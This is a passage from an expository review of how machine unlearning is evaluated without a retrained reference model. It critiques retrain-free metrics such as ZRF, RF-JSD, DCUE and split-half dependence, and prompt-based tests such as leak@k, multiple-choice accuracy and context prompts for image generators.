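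### When the method and the metric share a target

Chundawat and colleagues introduced ZRF together with their unlearning method, which trains a "student" to imitate two "teachers". The student starts as a copy of the original model. On retained examples it learns to reproduce the original model's outputs, and on forgotten ones it learns to reproduce those of a randomly initialised network. For a forgotten example $x$, the training loss is

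$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big),$$

where $S$ is the student and $T$ the random network. ZRF then measures the JS divergence between the same two outputs. A high ZRF for this method shows that training reached its objective, which was to make the outputs on the forget set look random. It gives no independent evidence that the model has forgotten. A method that brought the model exactly to the retrained model's behaviour would get a lower ZRF and appear worse.

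They also tried a teacher trained for one pass through half of the retain set. With this teacher, the JS divergence between the unlearned and retrained models fell from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets but rose from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms. A little training on the retain set therefore doesn't reliably make a random network a good substitute for a retrained one.

### Unseen images in place of a retrained model

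Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, replace the random network with the original model, tested on images it has never seen. A retrained model has never seen the forget set, so they assume that it would treat those images much as the original model treats other unseen images of the same kind. They call their measure Retrain-Free Jensen-Shannon Divergence, or RF-JSD. With $k$ classes,

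$$\text{RF-JSD} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\mathrm{JS}(P_c, Q_c),$$

where $P_c$ is the unlearned model's average output on the forgotten images of class $c$, and $Q_c$ is the original model's average output on unseen images of that class. If the unlearned model gives forgotten cats an average of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the original model gives unseen cats 0.8 and 0.2, that class contributes about 0.014 with base-2 logarithms.

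RF-JSD is easier to interpret than ZRF because its best value is always zero. Spartalis and colleagues describe the reference for ZRF as the original model's score against the random network. That matches the earlier proposal if one computes the score on unseen images, but on the forget set it would be the score of a model that has forgotten nothing.

To check RF-JSD, they compared it with the ordinary JS divergence between the unlearned and retrained models. They did this for two architectures and several image collections, in ten combinations, with forget sets of between 10% and 50% of the training data. The correlation was between 0.84 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.92. (A correlation of 1 means that one score is an exact straight-line function of the other, and 0 means no linear relation.)

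These correlations are encouraging but less precise than they look. The reported p-values imply that each correlation comes from nine points, which fits the nine unlearning methods in the comparison. With nine points, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97. One bad model can also produce a high correlation almost by itself. When the vision transformer had to forget 10% of CIFAR-10, the ordinary divergence, in units of one ten-thousandth, was 0.12 for the random-teacher method and between 0.01 and 0.03 for the other eight. A measure that only distinguished the random-teacher model from the rest would still correlate well, so a high correlation is little help in choosing between the other eight methods.

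The divergences are also strangely small. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 whose only unlearning step was further training on the retain set classified 40% of the forgotten images correctly, while the retrained model classified 57% correctly, yet the average divergence between their outputs was 0.0007. Some extra averaging may have shrunk the numbers. That would not affect the correlations, but it makes the absolute values hard to use.

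Averaging within a class hides differences between individual images. If the original model gives every unseen cat image a probability of 0.8, an unlearned model could match that average by giving one forgotten cat image 1.0 and another 0.6, even though it might still remember the first.

Spartalis and colleagues then used RF-JSD where they couldn't retrain, on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The forget set had 5,000 images. In the same units as before, the scores were:

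| Model | RF-JSD |
|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 1.22 |
| LoTUS | 1.11 |
| SSD | 1.23 |
| SCRUB | 1.24 |
| Random labels | 1.80 |
| SalUn | 1.83 |
| Gradient difference (NegGrad+) | 2.17 |
| Further training on the retain set | 2.22 |
| UNSIR | 2.54 |
| Random teacher | 3.16 |

Eight of the nine methods score worse than the unchanged original model, which scores 1.22. They may have moved the model away from the retrained one, but we can't tell how much of the 1.22 is due to memory. The forget set has about five images per class, and the average output on five images differs by chance from the average on another five, so even a retrained model would not score zero. We could estimate this floor by computing RF-JSD between two random halves of the unseen images with the original model, much as the seed baseline does for retrained models. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether LoTUS's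 improvement of 0.11 is most of what was possible or very little of it.

LoTUS is the team's own unlearning method, and it shares a target with RF-JSD, as the random-teacher method does with ZRF. LoTUS blurs the model's outputs on the forget set until

$$\text{accuracy of unlearned model on forget set} = \text{accuracy of original model on unseen set}.$$

RF-JSD compares the same two models on the same two sets, using probabilities instead of accuracy. The overlap is looser than in ZRF, because matching accuracies doesn't guarantee matching probabilities. In most of the experiments that included a retrained model, LoTUS also does well by the ordinary divergence from that model. But the only outside check in the ImageNet comparison is a membership attack, whose accuracy fell from 71% to 61%.

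### Correcting for what fine-tuning changes

For a language model fine-tuned on private data, there is another candidate for an ignorant model: the same model before fine-tuning. In TOFU that is plain Llama-2-7B, which differs from the retrained model because it has never learned the style of the answers. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, try to subtract that difference. Their measure, Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE), works as follows:

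1. GPT-4o-mini turns each correct answer into a fill-in-the-blank question and extracts the words that fill the blank. For Carmen Montenegro's genre these would be "Historical Fiction". This keeps the score from depending on stock phrases. A manual check of 200 answers from the forget set found that 97% of the extractions were right.
2. The evaluator records the probabilities that the unlearned model and the base model (the one before fine-tuning) give to the tokens of these words.
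3. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between cumulative curves, as in TOFU's test, gives the distance $S_f$ between the two models' probabilities on the forget set.
4. The same calculation on validation questions, which resemble the training questions but played no part in fine-tuning, gives a distance $S_v$. This estimates how much fine-tuning changes a model's answers about things it hasn't learned.
5. The corrected distance is

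$$S_{\text{corr}} = S_f - \min(S_v, S_f),$$

which is the difference between the two, or zero if $S_v$ is larger. The evaluator converts it to a p-value, as in TOFU's forget quality.

Suppose fine-tuning shifts the curves by 0.20 on the validation questions. An unlearned model with a gap of 0.22 on the forget set has a corrected gap of 0.02, and the p-value is 1. If its gap is 0.50, the corrected gap is 0.30, and with 400 probabilities from each model the p-value is about $5\times10^{-16}$.

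Miao and colleagues tested the correction against retraining on a modified version of TOFU. They drew 100 different validation sets of 400 questions and applied DCUE to the original model and the retrained model each time. They checked the resulting p-values against those from a direct comparison with the retrained model. The two agreed in all 200 trials for Llama-2-7B, and in all but one for the smaller Phi-1.5B. They show this agreement in a plot but give no correlation coefficient.

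These trials cover only a model that has forgotten nothing and one that never learned the material. Those are the easiest cases to tell apart, and an evaluator will rarely have either. Whether the correction works for a model that has partly forgotten the material is an open question, and there is some reason for doubt because the formula subtracts distances between curves. By the triangle inequality, the true distance between the unlearned and retrained models is at least $S_f$ minus the distance between the base and retrained models, and it can be much larger. Even if $S_v$ estimates the base-to-retrained distance perfectly, $S_{\text{corr}}$ is only a lower limit on the true distance.

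The evaluator also measures $S_v$ on the unlearned model. If unlearning has damaged the model so badly that it gives every meaningful word a probability near zero, its gap from the base model is about as large on the validation questions as on the forget set. The corrected gap is then close to zero and the p-value close to 1, as for perfect forgetting. Like TOFU's forget quality, DCUE therefore needs a separate check that the model still works.

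None of the six unlearning methods that Miao and colleagues tested came close to having this problem. The table gives the p-values for Llama-2-7B. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, had the highest p-value of the six on every task.

| Share of data to forget | 2% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $1\times10^{-33}$ | $4\times10^{-51}$ |
| SimNPO | $4\times10^{-8}$ | $1\times10^{-30}$ | $3\times10^{-42}$ |
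| Retrained model | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also divide each score by the original model's, and on the largest task SimNPO's ratio is 688 million. This ratio overstates SimNPO's progress because p-values exaggerate small changes when there is a lot of data. If the usual formula for the p-value applies, the corrected gap shrank by only about 9%, which is more direct evidence that SimNPO left most of the gap in place.

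DCUE is more stable than the truth ratio when a model is later changed, which is useful because developers keep fine-tuning deployed models on new data or removing other records. Miao and colleagues made such changes to the retrained model, which should score as having completely forgotten both before and after. When they made it unlearn other examples, the p-value from the truth-ratio test moved by 0.63 for Phi-1.5B and 0.54 for Llama-2-7B, while the DCUE score stayed the same. Part of that stability probably comes from setting negative distances to zero, since a model can then change somewhat without affecting its score.

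DCUE is restricted to fine-tuning data, on the grounds that pretraining data is mostly public and rarely leads to deletion requests. But the court ruling on Google's search results, described in the first section, was about public pages. If the subject also appeared in pretraining, the base model knows about it, and an unlearned model could match the base model without having forgotten the subject.

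### Splitting the forget set in half

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, look for a trace of training in the forget set as a whole. Their idea is that examples that shaped the same parameters leave related patterns in the model's internal activations, and that unseen examples don't. They call the procedure Split-half Dependence Evaluation:

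1. Take a sample of the forget set, for example 1,000 images, and split it at random into two halves of $n$ images.
2. Run both halves through the unlearned model and record the activations of its second-to-last layer.
3. Compute the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence between the halves:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{Tr}(KHLH).$$

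The matrix $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of images in the first half, measured by the same kind of score as in Ribero and colleagues' kernel tests. $L$ contains the similarities for the second half. $H$ subtracts averages, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal.

4. Shuffle the second half 200 times and recompute HSIC each time, which gives a distribution of 200 values.
5. Repeat all this for a set of retained training images and a set of test images. If the forget set's distribution is closer to that of the test images, by JS divergence, conclude that the model treats the forget set as unseen.

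The retrained model's replacement here is the unlearned model itself, on images whose status the evaluator already knows.

The word "dependence" may be misleading. HSIC normally compares paired measurements, such as the height and weight of the same person. Here the pairing between the halves is arbitrary, and shuffling replaces it with other arbitrary pairings. If $\bar k$ and $\bar l$ are the average similarities within the two halves, the average of HSIC over all shuffles is about

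$$\frac{(1-\bar k)(1-\bar l)}{n}.$$

The value depends only on how spread out the activations are within each half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher values for training images to an influence that the images share through training, but the calculation is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that a trained network spreads out the activations of its training images more than those of unseen images. If so, the procedure can still work, but an unlearning method might pass it just by making the forgotten images' activations less spread out.

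They tested the procedure on retrained models, where they knew which images were in the training data. They sampled subsets from the retain and forget sets and checked whether the procedure correctly identified which set each came from. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of positive results that are correct with the share of actual positives found. Guessing at random gives about 0.5 here, and labelling every subset "training data" gives 0.67. The forget set below is 10% of the data.

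| Classifier and data | 400 images | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| AllCNN, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The procedure works very well for ResNet-18, but it hardly works for AllCNN, a smaller network, unless the subsets are large. It also needs a model that responds differently to its training images than to unseen ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F1 was 0.69 after a tenth of the training and 0.95 after four fifths, when the network fitted its training images more closely. A simpler method, which compares the activations using the Wasserstein distance (a standard distance between distributions), did clearly worse with 400 images but about as well with 2,000.

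Zhang and colleagues report these F1 scores instead of a correlation with retrain-based scores. They did compare real unlearning methods with a retrained model. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with 10% of the data to forget.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Membership attack success | Subsets judged unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Random labels | 99% | 0.29 | 83% |
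| Sparsity | 91% | 0.42 | 54% |
| SalUn | 99% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99% | 0.30 | 4% |

The membership attack doesn't distinguish Unroll from the retrained model, but the split-half procedure classifies nearly all the forgotten subsets as training data for Unroll's model. The paper presents this as evidence that existing measures overstate forgetting. The result supports that claim for this attack, which uses one rule for all images and so is of the weak kind that Hayes and colleagues criticised. Accuracy already showed a difference, since Unroll's model is right on 99% of the forget set and the retrained model on 93%. But judged by accuracy, training on random labels would fail too, whereas it passes the split-half procedure. Training on random labels may remove the trace, or it may just make the activations look like those of unseen images. The experiment can't separate these explanations.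 The result for Sparsity is also doubtful, because on that model the procedure got an F1 of only about 0.6 on subsets of known status.

The procedure also requires keeping suitable reference images. Zhang and colleagues could not apply it when a random choice of references gave no clear difference between training and test images. They add that it can't distinguish deliberate unlearning from a general decline in the model. It also works on groups of hundreds of images, so it can't show whether the model has forgotten a single photograph.

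### A random subset or a whole subject

The four measures rest on different assumptions about the missing retrained model.

| Measure | Replacement for the retrained model | Evidence of agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ZRF (Chundawat and colleagues) | Score on a test set, relative to a random network | Matching ZRF did not give the closest outputs |
| RF-JSD (Spartalis and colleagues) | Original model on unseen images of the same classes | Correlations of 0.84 to 0.99, each over nine methods |
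| DCUE (Miao and colleagues) | Base model, corrected with unseen questions | Close agreement, for original and retrained models only |
| Split-half dependence (Zhang and colleagues) | Unlearned model on unseen and retained images | F1 from 0.45 to 1.00 on retrained models |

Unseen examples work well as replacements when the forget set is a random subset of the training data. If a classifier must forget 500 of its 5,000 cat pictures, the retrained model still learns about cats from the other 4,500, so it will treat the 500 much as the original model treats cat pictures it has never seen. The original model learned from slightly more cat pictures, but this should make little difference.

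The assumption fails when the forget set contains everything the model learned about a subject. Suppose the original model, trained on hundreds of pictures of rockets, correctly classifies 80% of rocket pictures it hasn't seen, because it has learned what rockets look like. To score well on RF-JSD, the unlearned model would then have to recognise about 80% of the forgotten rockets too, but Chundawat and colleagues found that a retrained model recognised 3%. A perfectly unlearned model would therefore score badly, while the original model would score well without having forgotten anything. ZRF's test-set substitute has the same problem if the test pictures are rockets and the score comes from the original model. If the test set mixes all the classes, its average score isn't specific to rockets.

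Spartalis and colleagues recognise the limit. Their theory assumes that the retain set still contains examples of the same class, and when they adapt LoTUS to forgetting a whole class, they drop the unseen images and aim for zero accuracy. That target suits a class whose label no longer appears in the training data, but it would be wrong for babies in the "people" class, on which the retrained model still scores 82%.

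The split-half procedure fails differently, because it also runs the unseen images through the unlearned model. A model that has forgotten all rockets treats the forgotten and unseen images alike, so it passes. But a model that has lost only its memory of the training images, and still recognises rockets in general, also passes. The procedure can therefore test whether the influence of those images is gone, but not whether the model has forgotten the subject.

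DCUE works best for a whole subject, provided that the base model had no knowledge of it. The base model serves as the example of a model without that knowledge, and the unseen questions are used only to correct for style. These questions should be about authors who are entirely absent from the fine-tuning data. If they are new questions about authors who appear in that data, fine-tuning will have taught the model some of the answers, and the correction will be too large.

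## What do answers to prompts about the subject show?

Most evaluations of unlearned language models are simpler than the measures in the previous section. The evaluator asks the model about the subject and scores the replies. These scores are *prompt-conditioned metrics*, because they describe how the model behaves on the chosen prompts.

Prompt-conditioned metrics can indicate knowledge that a model doesn't have and miss knowledge that it still has. If an unlearned model answers that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, it may remember her, or it may have guessed. If it gives a different answer, it may have forgotten her, or it may have given the right genre in words that the scorer doesn't recognise.

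### From a reply to a score

Two of these metrics are the word overlap (ROUGE-L) between the reply and a reference answer, and the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. Evaluators usually take a low value on either one as a sign of forgetting.

Other scores try to compare meaning instead of wording, and *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them. *Cosine similarity* converts the reply and the reference answer into lists of numbers and measures the angle between them. The *entailment score* comes from a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and it is 1 if the reply implies the reference answer and 0 if not. "Montenegro writes romance" would probably get a high cosine similarity to the right answer, because both sentences are about the same author and question, but it should get an entailment score of 0.

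In a multiple-choice test, the prompt contains a question and usually four options, and the evaluator takes the letter with the highest probability under the model as its answer. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right, and evaluators treat that accuracy as complete forgetting.

An evaluator can also give a second language model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and ask it to grade the reply. The instructions given to this *judge model* determine what counts as forgetting. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues ask the judge for a 0 or a 1. For WMDP, the test of knowledge related to weapons, they ask for a grade from 1 to 3 because a reply can reveal part of an answer.

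Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made a Llama model forget the Harry Potter books and measured the result with a *familiarity* score. The model continues prompts related to the books, and GPT-4 rates how much book-specific knowledge each continuation reveals. A low score counts as forgetting.

For image generators, a classifier replaces the judge. The evaluator asks for pictures of the subject and counts how many the classifier labels as something else, as in the Van Gogh experiment described earlier.

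### Right answers with low scores

The easiest way to get a low word overlap is to break the model. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 TOFU authors. When they prompted it with a question about what one author's parents did for a living, the output was the word "always" repeated. The word overlap and the probability of the right answer were both 0.00, which looks perfect if lower scores are treated as better.

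The same model gave fluent replies when treated with NPO, the gentler variant of gradient ascent. Li and colleagues asked it which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books in. The reference answer is "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." The model replied, "She mainly writes in English." This is correct, even though unlearning had reduced the word overlap with the reference answer from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06. Li and colleagues call this *spurious unlearning*.

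English is an easy guess, so this example proves little on its own. Their wider comparison is better evidence. They collected many likely replies from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had a judge rate how close each was in meaning to the reference answer. The NPO model's replies were only slightly less similar to the reference answer than the most probable fifth of the original model's replies, and considerably more similar than the retrained model's. But on the same forgetting task, a version of NPO that also trains on the retain set scored 0.58, the same as the retrained model, on a composite of four automatic memorisation scores.

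Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call the *squeezing effect*. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so reducing one increases others. Suppose a model gives the reference answer about Montenegro's genre a probability of 0.6, a paraphrase of it 0.3, and the wrong answer "romance" 0.1. Unlearning cuts the probability of the reference answer tenfold, to 0.06. If the other two replies keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to about 0.7 and "romance" to about 0.24. The model still gives the right genre 77% of the time, compared with 90% before.

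In practice, the proportions change because training against one sentence also affects similar ones. Li and colleagues tracked the probabilities during unlearning and found that both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the original model's other likely replies more probable. Gradient ascent later made these replies less probable too as it ruined the model, while NPO kept them probable.

Scoring can also fail when a model answers in a different language from the question. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, invented 40 people with seven attributes each, such as birthday, religion and hobby. They wrote a question and answer for each attribute in five languages and fine-tuned two models until they answered nearly all the questions correctly. They then unlearned some of the people by gradient difference, using only the English text. Afterwards,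 Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, still answered in the language of the question, but Qwen2, a multilingual model, answered most questions in Chinese, whatever language they were in.

The table gives scores for English questions about the people the models should have forgotten. The last column is the share of replies that ChatGPT judged to contain the right information in any language.

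| Model | Exact match | Word overlap | Judge finds the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Word overlap suggests that Qwen2 has forgotten everything and Llama 2 hardly anything, but the judge finds no difference between them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 switched languages because the training penalised only English words, so the model could avoid the penalty by giving the same answer in Chinese. The switching almost disappeared when they used all five languages for unlearning. An evaluator who also checked the people the model should remember would have noticed a problem. Qwen2's word overlap was 0.00 on English questions about them too, though the judge found the right information in 90% of those replies.

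Refusals also get low scores, even when the model still gives the right answer a high probability, as the DPO model did in the LoKU experiments. The model's owner may want a refusal, but Hu and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a model should respond after unlearning. A model that matches the retrained one may invent facts about the forgotten author, and a standard "I don't know" may reveal what was removed.

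### High scores without memory

Llama 2's word overlap of 0.87 in the table above errs in the opposite direction, overstating what the model remembers. Hwang and colleagues built their reference answers from templates, with one sentence pattern for each attribute. A model that remembers the pattern but gives the wrong hobby therefore differs from the reference answer by only a word or two. The judge found the right information in fewer than half of Llama 2's replies.

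The judge's figure may itself overstate how much the model remembers. A model that knew only the possible values of each attribute could often guess right. There were two genders, three religions, three levels of education, ten countries, sixteen hobbies and twenty jobs. If we treat the birthday as impossible to guess, the expected share of correct answers is

$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac12+\frac13+\frac13+\frac1{10}+\frac1{16}+\frac1{20}+0\right)\approx 0.20,$$

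and it rises to about 0.27 if the first name gives away the gender. The exact-match and judge scores on forgotten people are all close to multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the forget set contained only two people. The 0.43 would then be 6 right answers out of 14, where guessing would give about 3 or 4. This is weak evidence that the model remembers anything about these people.

A judge that checks only whether a reply contains the right answer can't tell whether the model remembered it, guessed it, or inferred it from knowledge the model was supposed to keep, such as inferring an author's birthplace from their name. An evaluator can estimate how often guesses and inferences produce right answers by asking a retrained model the same questions, or by asking questions of the same form about invented people who weren't in the model's training data.

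### Accuracy below chance

Multiple-choice tests have a known guessing rate, which makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose an unlearned model answers 16 of 200 four-option questions correctly, or 8%. This may look like more thorough forgetting than 25%. But a model that guessed at random would get 50 right on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{200\times0.25\times0.75}\approx 6.1.$$

The model is 34 answers below that average, more than five standard errors, so bad luck can practically be ruled out.

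One explanation is that unlearning taught the model to avoid the right answers. To do this so consistently, it must still have information about which answers are right. The other explanation is position bias. If the model always chooses D, and D happens to be right for only 16 of the 200 questions, it will score 8% whatever it knows. The evaluator can tell these apart by shuffling the options and asking again. A model that always chooses D will now score about 25%, while one that avoids the right answers will still score about 8%.

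By the same calculation, a score near 25% is only weak evidence that a model has forgotten the subject. With 200 questions, any score from 19% to 31% is compatible with guessing. A model that knew the answers to ten of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 29%, which is within that range.

For some tests, 25% is also the wrong target. Li and colleagues report that seven unlearning methods reduced a model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP from 64% to between 26% and 29%, and they treat scores closer to 25% as more thorough forgetting. But O'Brien and colleagues found that many of the answers in this test can be guessed from the length of the options, so a model that had lost the biology but could still use such hints might score well above 25%. Some of the drop may therefore be a loss of general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell,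 from 58% to between 43% and 55%.

### One reply or a hundred

Evaluators usually collect one reply per question by *greedy decoding*, which always chooses the most probable next token and so makes the results repeatable. Deployed chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so they can also give less likely replies.

Suppose a model reveals a forgotten fact in 1% of its randomly sampled replies. The greedy reply will probably be one of the harmless ones, and the evaluator will record no leak. But if a user asks the same question 100 times, the probability of at least one leak is

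$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

It would take 299 samples to have a 95% chance of catching the leak.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this into a metric that works with any score between 0 and 1. If $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are the scores of $k$ sampled replies to the same question, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big],$$

the expected score of the most revealing reply. Taking the highest of exactly $k$ samples gives a noisy estimate, so they draw a larger number $n$, for example 200, and average over every possible group of $k$. When each reply simply leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the $n$ replies leak, the estimate is

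$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 leaks in 200 replies, the estimated chance of at least one leak in 10 attempts is about 0.10.

They applied the metric to TOFU, WMDP and news articles from the MUSE benchmark. In almost all settings, leak@$k$ rose sharply with the number of samples. They explain that unlearning may suppress only the first token of a secret. In one example, greedy decoding never chose the token "1", but when sampling produced it, the model gave high probability to "3" and then "years".

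However, the ranking of unlearning methods hardly depended on the number of samples, and it agreed with the ranking from greedy replies. Greedy decoding may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, even though it understates how much each one leaks.

Repeated sampling also makes lucky guesses more common. One of the news questions is about which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer, 669, comes from an article in the forget set. With greedy decoding, the retrained model replied with meaningless codes, and three unlearned models also failed to answer. When each model was sampled 64 times, the most revealing reply contained 669 for all three unlearned models and for the retrained one, which presumably guessed a number close to 666. So the appearance of 669 in the unlearned models' replies is not evidence that they remember the article.

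Leak@$k$ therefore needs a comparison with a retrained model given the same number of attempts. RULE, the unlearning method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples replies from the model and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU it brought the entailment-based score almost to zero, even with 128 samples. But a model with no information about an author would sometimes produce the right answer by chance in 128 attempts, at least on questions with few plausible answers. A score near zero may therefore mean that the unlearned model has learned to avoid the right answers, as in the multiple-choice example.

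### Beyond the wording of the forget set

Even with a perfect scorer and thousands of samples, a prompting test covers only the questions it includes. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tested whether results on the forget set carry over to text derived from it. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model on 12 novels and their fan fiction, then made it unlearn one of the novels, a fantasy. The further a fan-fiction sentence was from that novel in the model's internal representations, the more it looked like text the model had not unlearned.

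They then built such derived texts automatically. They trained the original model further on the forget set to see which other sentences this made more probable. They repeatedly rewrote sentences from the forget set to move them away from the originals in the model's internal representations, and kept only fluent sentences that the extra training had made more probable, since the model can evidently learn something about these from the forget set. Each derived set had 100 sentences.

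Jia and colleagues did this for three language models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods, which gave 18 unlearned models. For each unlearned model, they computed seven metrics on the forget set and on the derived sentences. They counted a metric as inconsistent if its averages on the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation.

| Forget set | Inconsistent comparisons | Derived text looks less forgotten | Derived text looks more forgotten |
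|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 15 | 2 |
| Biology related to weapons | 22 of 42 | 15 | 7 |

Overall, 61% of the comparisons were inconsistent, usually because the derived text looked less forgotten. Most of the seven metrics use the probabilities that a model gives to a text, and none scores answers to questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompt tests.

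The inconsistency may also have existed before unlearning. A language model helped to write the derived sentences, and models tend to assign such text high probability. Separating this effect from incomplete forgetting would require comparing how much each metric changed between the original and unlearned models on the two sets of sentences. Because Jia and colleagues looked for sentences on which the metrics might disagree, the 61% figure is not an estimate of how often the metrics would disagree on ordinary text.

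They left question-based tests out of the experiment because they consider such tests impractical. They argue that the questions would have to cover everything one can infer from the forget set to test it fully.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, try to cover at least some of these inferences. Suppose a model no longer answers questions about where Anna works, but still states that she shares an office with Ben and that Ben works at a certain bank. Anyone who asks about both can work out her employer. Wei, Niu and colleagues extract related facts from the model, arrange them as a graph, and score each fact by the model's confidence in it. They then use a strong language model to judge whether the forgotten fact follows from the rest. They calibrated its judgments against human evaluations and found that existing tests tend to overestimate forgetting.

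Whether an inferable fact counts as a failure depends on the goal. If Ben's record is in the retain set, a retrained model would support the same inference about Anna, so her record may no longer influence the unlearned model at all. But if the goal was to keep her employer secret, the inference is a leak. The judge may also be better than the unlearned model at combining facts, so this test suits cases where the user does the reasoning.

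### Mixed prompts and context cues

Benchmarks usually ask about forgotten and retained material in separate prompts, but users mix the two. For their benchmark BLUR, Hu and colleagues put one question of each kind into the same prompt, such as a question about Harry Potter followed by one about a different fantasy series. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the retained question appeared in the unlearned model's reply. The table gives the word overlap after gradient ascent.

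| Forgotten subject | Retained question alone | Both questions together |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Hazardous biology and chemistry | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Famous people | 0.25 | 0.09 |

These figures concern the loss of retained knowledge, not leaks of forgotten material. A model that seems to have forgotten only what it was meant to may fail on retained material when the forgotten subject appears next to it. Some of the drop may not come from unlearning, because a model can word its answer differently when the question comes second. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, even the original model explained Euler's theorem differently when given the combined prompt. They don't report the original model's average overlap on the combined prompts, which would show how much of the drop to expect without unlearning.

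Their second test avoids this problem by using multiple choice. They took questions on subjects such as algebra and replaced a wrong option with a term from the forget set, such as the name of a viral protein, leaving the right answer unchanged. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB did about as well as before. But the swap lowered accuracy from 61% to 50% for a model treated with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representations of text from the forget set.

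A prompt to an image generator can suggest the subject without naming it. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested 13 unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles as the objects to forget. Some prompts named the object, and others gave only words that often accompany it in picture captions. For horses, such a prompt might describe a jockey at a racetrack. The researchers generated about 200 pictures for each kind of prompt, and a classifier assigned each picture to one of 65 concepts.

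The table gives averages over the five objects for some of the methods. The last column shows how well the model could still draw related things, such as donkeys after forgetting horses, as a percentage of the original model's performance.

| Model | Object appears when named | Object appears from context alone | Related objects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% | 89% |
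| SEOT | 17.4% | 24.5% | 85% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 9.0% | 72% |
| SLD | 0.4% | 0.5% | 59% |
| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18% |

Testing only with prompts that name the object can overstate how much of it a method has removed. On those prompts, AdvUnlearn removed almost all of the object, but with context prompts the object still appeared about 15% as often as in the original model's pictures. With SEOT, it appeared about 42% as often. Context prompts don't always give the worse result, since UCE removed about the same share of the objects with both kinds of prompt.

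The classifier recognises 97% of labelled images of the five objects and has a false-positive rate of 0.55%. SLD's rate of 0.5% on context prompts is therefore about what the classifier would report if the object never appeared. But these error rates may not hold for the distorted pictures that an unlearned model can produce. For example, if the classifier labels a distorted horse as a donkey, the test counts this as forgetting.

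STEREO removes almost every trace of the objects, but the last column shows that it also leaves the model hardly able to draw anything related to them. None of the 13 methods both suppressed the object in more than 90% of pictures from prompts that named it and preserved more than 80% of the ability to draw related objects. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap in how the model represents the objects. STEREO did the most damage with dogs, whose representation overlaps most with those of related animals, and the least with castles, which overlap least.

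This experiment didn't include a retrained model, so we don't know what one would draw. A model that had never trained on a picture of a horse would still have to draw something under the jockey. A target of 0% for context prompts is therefore based on a decision about what the model may draw, rather than a measurement of what a model without that training would draw.

### The case for prompt tests

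Despite these errors, prompt tests have advantages. Asking 200 questions 100 times each, for a total of 20,000 short replies, takes far less computation than retraining a large model once. An evaluator doesn't need the training data or the model's parameters to collect the replies, so an outsider can test a deployed product. The test also covers any filters outside the model. The evaluator can't tell whether a filter or the model is responsible for a harmless reply, but this may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the product will output.

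Prompt tests also measure the outputs users see, which is what matters when the aim is only to control a model's outputs. Some replies are strong evidence alone. When the unlearned model in Cho and colleagues' experiment recited the forget set's answer about Al-Kuwaiti's parents, a guess could be ruled out without a retrained model. The main difficulty is interpreting the absence of such replies. Hu and colleagues say that tests like their own benchmark can't guarantee that unlearning has happened, but are useful for catching common failures.

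### What a prompt set must contain

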